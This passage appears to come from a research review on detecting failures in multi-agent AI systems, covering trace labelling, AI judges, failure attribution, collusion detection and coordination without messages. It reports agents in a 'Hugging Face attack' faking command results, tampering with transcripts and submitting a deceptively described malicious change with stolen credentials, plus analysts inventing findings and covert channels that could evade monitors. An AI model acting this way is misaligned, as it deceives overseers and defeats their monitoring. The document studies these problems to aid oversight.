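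### Labelling traces with a guide

Researchers begin with a coding guide, which contains a definition of each label and rules for borderline cases. A guide to hidden unfinished work, for example, might need a rule on whether a report of "mostly done" counts. Two or more people then label the same traces independently. If they often disagree, the researchers revise the guide and try again. Finally, a language model, called a judge, applies the guide to the remaining traces, and the researchers compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

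Estimates can vary widely depending on the definition used. In their study of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues used a model to estimate that at least 20% of agents had a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering.

Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when a label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

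κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of traces on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 traces and each marks 50 as hiding unfinished work, but only 25 of these are the same. They agree on 95% of the traces. But two people who each marked 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

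Published scores are mostly higher than this. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 among people who sorted failures on software tasks by cause, such as an agent's mistake or a defect in the task. For MAST, kappa was 0.88. Agreement seems to be harder to reach on finer questions. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked experts which agent caused a failure and at which step. Before the experts discussed their answers, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

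The best judge in *Verifying the Verifiers* could run code and tests, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute failures to the task when the agent was at fault. A company that relied on one of these weaker judges would undercount its agents' mistakes, and labelling more traces with it would not correct the bias.

Judges do much worse when they have to recognise many types of failure. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models apply MAST's 14 labels to 851 traces. They scored each model by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare failures count as much as common ones. A label's F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct) and R is recall (the share of true cases it finds). The larger model, gpt-5.4, scored 0.372 and the smaller,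 gpt-mini, scored 0.173.

Liu and colleagues then told each judge how the agents were connected, for example in a pipeline, around a central agent or through a shared pool of messages. They also gave it the usual rate of each failure in groups connected that way, taken from 400 other traces. The smaller model's score doubled to 0.350, while the larger model's rose only to 0.399. When a program worked out the connections from the trace, the smaller model scored 0.346, at about 6% of the projected cost of using the larger one on 1,000 traces.

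Part of the gain may come from better guessing, since a judge with information about which failures are common can score higher without reading more carefully. It might also miss unusual failures more often. The reference labels came mostly from another language model, so these scores largely measure how far two models agree, although the researchers did relabel 200 traces chosen to cover the different groups.

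### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The researchers defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

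Newer methods follow information through the run. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and a second agent used it at step 16 to compare two top-ten lists. The answer at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. The table was correct, but the second agent had left *Demon Slayer* off one of the lists, so the decisive error was at step 16. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of how information passes between steps, mark suspicious steps, trace their effects and then choose the decisive one.

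Deng and colleagues tested their method on Who&When and on 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known. The table compares Deng and colleagues' method with a simple one that gives the judge the whole trace and prompts it for an answer. Both used the model GLM-5.2.

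| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, simple method | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, simple method | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

DeFA identified both the agent at fault and the exact step more accurately than the seven other methods on each benchmark. But accuracy depends more on the benchmark than on the method. The simple method found the exact step about four times as often on Who&When Pro, perhaps because an inserted error stands out in a run that was otherwise going well. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would read natural failures.

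The last column suggests that the simple method can often direct a person to the right part of a trace. On Who&When, it came within three steps of the error almost as often as DeFA did, and slightly more often with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Knowing which steps are linked does not show which agent made the mistake, because an agent can pass on a false claim faithfully or misread a true one. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examined this problem in 1,228 failed runs. Giving the judge only the links had mixed results. Adding a check of whether each agent had used its source correctly raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where they tested it. Checking every possible handoff was usually no better than checking the 13% to 23% that seemed most relevant.

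Accuracy falls further when text is missing from the trace. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs, recording everything each agent received and produced. Their main method found the right step in 30% of runs when given the full record, but in only 17% when given just the agents' outputs. Its accuracy in naming the agent fell from 66% to 54%. By default, OpenTelemetry traces contain neither the inputs nor the text of the outputs, so a judge working from them would probably do even worse.

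For these scores, the judge also knew the correct answer to the agents' task, which an operator of a live system often doesn't know. Without the answer, its step accuracy on the full records fell to 26%. When the judge knew the answer, being able to rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy from 30% to 33%.

### Whether there is one responsible step

Benchmarks define the right answer differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a verifier meant to catch such errors approves it at step 7. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is at step 5. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier approved the invented fact. The same answer from a judge could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

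In some failed runs, no single correction would have prevented the failure. In those cases, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead looks for every uncorrected error that contributed. Runs often contain several errors. In TRAIL, a collection described in *CatchBench* (2026), people found 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace.

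*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the others also marked it about 48% of the time. One reason is that experts differ about what the agents should have done. An expert who expected the agents to search the web first will find fault with a step that looks reasonable to one who would have let them start by writing code.

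In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at this task than earlier benchmarks suggested. They had models rank the steps and compared each ranking with the experts', giving the most weight to the steps that most experts had marked. A perfect match scored 1. On short runs, averaging 8 steps, the best model scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. On longer runs, averaging 33 steps, the best score was 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. Ambiguous labels therefore explain part of the earlier poor results, but the models still had trouble with long runs.

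An operator making repairs may not need to choose which agent to blame. In the example with the invented fact, the operator could fix both the agent that made it up and the verifier that approved it. The choice matters more if the agents belong to different companies and one company has to pay.

### When most alarms are false

The benchmarks for naming the agent and the step contain only failed runs. In a live system, most runs may be normal, and the judge has to find the few that are not. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 contains collusion, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm on 2% of the others. In 100,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

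| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No collusion | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4%, are real. Catching every case of collusion would raise this share to only about 5%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about 8%.

A second check can help much more. If another detector with the same accuracy examines the 2,088 runs and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will flag 81 of the 90 real cases and about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. About 67% of the runs flagged by both detectors are real cases. However, the two checks together miss 19 real cases, while the first alone misses 10.

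The improvement depends on the two detectors making independent errors. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 999 of them remain and only 7.5% of the confirmed alarms are real. Running the same model again is therefore a poor second check. A study by In and colleagues found that different models disagreed more than repeated runs of one model did, and that combining models gave better rankings. But models from different companies also share many errors, so a check that uses different evidence may be better. For example, if a judge suspects from the messages that two sellers are colluding, an analyst could force a price cut and watch the response.

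People can measure how well the detector works by reading a stratified sample, which takes a set number of runs from each group. A simple random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about one case of collusion, whereas people who read 200 of the runs with alarms should find about nine. The 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that are real would then be roughly 2% to 8%.

Measuring what the detector missed is much harder. If people read 1,000 of the runs without alarms and find no collusion, up to about 0.3% of such runs could still contain it. That would be nearly 300 missed cases, so the detector could be catching anywhere from less than a quarter of the collusion to all of it. Planting known cases takes less work, but like the inserted errors in Who&When Pro, they may be easier to find than real ones.

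Human readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly see collusion in 2% of honest runs, they will add about four false cases to the nine real ones in the 200 runs.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Wijk and colleagues had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis of their transcripts, often by directing large teams of sub-agents. The agents used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers say that without AI, the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the six days they had.

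The researchers also describe these analysts as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect there are other errors they have not caught. They think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

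The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both analysts leaned toward the agent's point of view, as one would expect if they ran the same model.

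GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They also worried that reading transcripts full of collusion could make an analyst more likely to collude.

The analysts could test some of their work against known answers. They hid known times and tried to predict them. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes. Tracing random messages back to who wrote them tested only whether the transcripts were complete, not whether the analysts had understood them.

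The model searched all the transcripts 12 times, once for each kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Analysts then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection that included some from each subcategory, though AI agents did most of the reading. This resembles a stratified sample, but it contained only passages that the search had already picked out, so it could reveal false alarms but not misses.

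The researchers' first search for deception missed agents that had faked the results of their own commands. After follow-up work uncovered this, they added a search for tampering, which found 96 transcripts with faked results. They treat 96 as a minimum because the new search still missed a fake they knew about, by the agent that had founded the message board. They also ran a text search for automated messages that agents had set up to report on the scoring of their tasks. It returned 351 results, and the researchers expect most of them to be false alarms.

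People did read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts, but an analyst had usually selected those parts. A person who checks only what an analyst has selected can catch a misleading summary but will seldom find something the analyst left out. Reading randomly chosen passages would help, although the researchers found that messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of the surrounding text.

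## Failures that no collectable record would reveal

Even a reader who made no mistakes would miss some failures in the traces. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent discuss a used bicycle but don't reach a deal, and an analyst wants to know whether they missed a sale that both agents' owners would have welcomed. The analyst may be unable to tell for three reasons, which are easy to confuse because a search of the log finds nothing in each case.

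| Problem | In the bicycle example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected the data | the software didn't store the agents' messages | a change of settings |
| Nobody can combine the data | one company knows the buyer's limit, another knows the seller's, and neither will reveal it | an agreement, a law or a trusted third party |
| Complete data would not settle the matter | neither owner ever worked out the price at which they would walk away | an experiment, or knowledge from outside the records |

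When default traces omit message text, changing the settings is enough to capture it. Records split between companies and lists of the variants a developer discarded may exist, but outsiders may be unable to get them. Hammond and colleagues expect the same obstacle in measuring what groups of agents can do together, since the data may be unavailable even to other model providers. An analyst who has the agents' instructions can often identify goals that outcomes can't reveal.

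The failures in this section would be hard to see even if every record were collected in one place. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from experiments. The experiment closest to live use is a market in which Anthropic's employees traded real belongings.

### Facts that nobody shared

Psychologists have long tested groups with "hidden profile" tasks. Every member receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and each also receives some private facts. Members can identify the right option only by combining their private facts, but nobody knows that the others have different information.

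*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose a safe place to go. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, West City has hotels with supplies, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and probably the tunnel, so the group should take the driveway to North Hill.

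If no agent mentions the private facts, the log contains a polite discussion of hotels and shelter, without errors or disagreement, followed by a message such as "I agree—let's choose East Town".

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in August 2026. Groups of four Claude agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, at least three of the four agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random voting would produce a correct majority 31% of the time, so most of the other models gained little or nothing from discussion.

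The figures don't measure how often deployed groups of agents go wrong, because the researchers arranged the shared facts to mislead. Li and colleagues kept only 57 of the 200 tasks they generated, the ones agents usually got wrong with their own set of facts and right with the full set.

The experiments are better evidence that the agents failed to share facts they could have used. Li and colleagues found that, across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. When they made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

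Longer discussions did not solve the problem. In a test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of messages (23%) and worse with 20 (13%). Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people spend much more of a discussion on facts they all know than on facts only one of them knows.

Anthropic describes two ways a private fact gets lost. An agent may mention it but not press the point once the others agree with each other, which leaves a message that an analyst can find. Or the agent may never mention it, so the fact appears only in that agent's input, perhaps among thousands of others that the agent was right to leave out. The researchers could recognise the loss because they had handed out the facts and knew the right answer, but a company's analyst usually has neither advantage.

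If the company has stored everything its agents read, it can still test the group's decisions by giving all of that material to a single agent and comparing the results. Suppose the two differ in 30 of 200 decisions. A person then has 30 decisions to check instead of 200. The single agent may be the one that is wrong, since single agents with all the facts scored from 44% to 98% in Li and colleagues' tests, depending on the model. The test also can't recover a fact that an agent could have looked up but didn't.

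The discussion can also provide a clue. In groups running the better models, agents made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me". A discussion in which nobody learns anything new is a mild warning, though this also happens in many live discussions because nobody has a decisive fact to add.

### Deals that nobody made

Private information can also prevent a bargain. Hammond and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't know the other side's limit has to weigh a better price against the risk of a refusal. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $60 for the bicycle and the seller would accept $50. The buyer's agent offers $45, the seller's agent asks for $65, and neither moves, so both owners miss a deal they would have accepted. The messages could have been exactly the same if the seller would have accepted no less than $65, in which case no deal was possible.

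More capable agents might still miss deals that would benefit both sides, because holding out can be each side's best strategy. Economists have proved that no trading procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale when the buyer's and seller's price limits are both private, so a missed deal does not always mean that an agent was faulty.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what people lose when their agent is weaker. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would like to sell and buy. Each received a budget of $100, and a Claude agent then traded for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and the employees exchanged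 the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus closed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, a broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was partly finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

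A log of the $38 sale would show a willing buyer and seller and no complaint, and the two missing deals would have no entries. Anthropic could measure these losses because it knew what each agent was trying to buy and sell, had assigned the models at random, and could compare the same goods across runs.

More deals aren't always better for the owner, either. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. The log would record a successful purchase, since it had no list of his possessions.

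Participants hardly seemed to notice which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because deals unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4.

Participants also ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which models they had been given. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The sample is too small to be sure, since the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. But these participants could compare four results, while a customer in a live market sees only one, so a company that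 waited for complaints would probably learn little about its weaker agents.

If a marketplace gave a stronger agent to randomly chosen users for a month, it could estimate how many deals the other users were missing on average, but it couldn't identify any particular missed deal.

### Coordination without messages

Sellers may also cooperate without exchanging anything. If two agents run on the same model, each may expect the other to decide as it does. Hammond and colleagues describe an agent that reasons, "my opponent will likely make the same choice as I", and therefore cooperates. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices.

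Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this idea into a formula. Each agent assumes that if it changes its plan, the other will make the same change with probability b. Take the two sellers of software licences from the pricing example, and suppose they can charge only $6 or $4.50. As before, each earns $36 if both charge $6, and a seller that cuts its price alone earns $40.50. If both cut, each earns $33.75. Staying at $6 is at least as good as cutting if

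36 ≥ 33.75b + 40.50(1 − b)

which means that b is at least ⅔. A seller that takes its rival's price as given has a b of 0, so it cuts. Two sellers that consider themselves similar enough can both stay at $6 without a message, an agreement or a threat.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with the same structure. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected, which corresponds to cutting the price. The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100%.

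Each of these rates comes from only ten answers, and sellers in a live market rarely receive a similarity score. The effect was also much weaker with more than two players, so it may be weaker in a market with many sellers.

Agents can also make matching choices without being asked to consider one another. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to pick one item from a short list, such as five years or five prizes. They measured how often two answers matched, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from random picks. On one set of questions, people scored 1.20 and three related Llama models together scored 2.21. With five options, those scores would mean two people match 24% of the time and two of the models 44%.

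In such cases, the log contains separate decisions and no event connecting them, because the connection comes from the models' training. A complete record of the agents' messages could even mislead an analyst into concluding that the agents acted independently, because it would show that they never communicated.

Reasoning text may help identify the cause of a choice. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge found that up to 96% of the reasoning at high similarity scores contained arguments about similar agents choosing alike. But the text can also suggest the wrong cause. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then just took the first option on the list.

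As with shared errors, a better test is to see what isolated copies of the agent do. If 90 of 100 charge $6, two sellers' matching prices are very weak evidence of a secret channel. Customers pay the high price whether or not there is a channel. To find out whether the agents' similarity is keeping the price up, the operator could tell some copies that their rival runs on a different model and see whether those copies charge less.

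### Messages hidden in ordinary text

In theory, agents can hide messages in ordinary text so well that no statistical test of the text would detect them, a threat that Hammond and colleagues discuss. The log would contain every word, but any pattern in those words would be equally likely with or without a hidden message (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The remaining evidence is what the recipient does. A hidden message is useful to the agents only if it changes somebody's behaviour, so an analyst can look for actions that depend on information only the sender had. In the blackjack test, for example, an analyst could check whether a player's bets followed its partner's secret count. The analyst must first rule out other sources of that information. If the recipient acts on the message only once, the match may be too weak to distinguish from luck.

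### Failures that have not happened yet

An analyst can estimate an upper limit on how common a failure is even when the log contains no examples of it. If the failure occurs in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

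Suppose a company has checked 100,000 runs and found no collusion. The upper limit on the rate is 3 / 100,000, or 0.003%. If the company expects ten million runs next year, it could still have as many as 300 cases. The limit also depends on the reader being able to recognise every case. If the reader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.006%.

The assumption that runs are independent matters far more. Suppose the 100,000 runs come from 20 deployments with 5,000 runs each, and every deployment has its own prompt and tools. If the prompt largely determines whether agents collude, then thousands of runs with one prompt provide little more information than a few. A rough correction from survey statistics replaces n with

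n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per deployment and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same deployment.

| Correlation within a deployment | Equivalent number of independent runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | about 1,960 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | about 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20 | about 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the limit about 50 times weaker. The company can't estimate the correlation for a failure it has never seen, but it could use a milder failure as a guide, for example by checking whether dropped handoffs are concentrated in a few deployments.

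All 100,000 runs also used the same model, so for a fault that depends on the model, the company has tested only one case. If that model lacks the fault, up to 95% of comparable models could still have it, at 95% confidence. A clean record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next version, unless there are other reasons to think the two behave alike.

When such a fault appears, it may appear in many places at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

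Some failures also happen only in a rare situation that affects every agent at once, such as a market crash. If all 100,000 runs took place on calm days, they don't show how the agents would behave in a crash. The company can stage a crash in a test, but the result is only reliable if the test closely resembles a real one. It can also search stored reasoning text for near misses. If agents in 40 of the runs considered an agreement with a rival and then dropped the idea, the absence of collusion is less reassuring than it would seem from the 0.003% limit alone.
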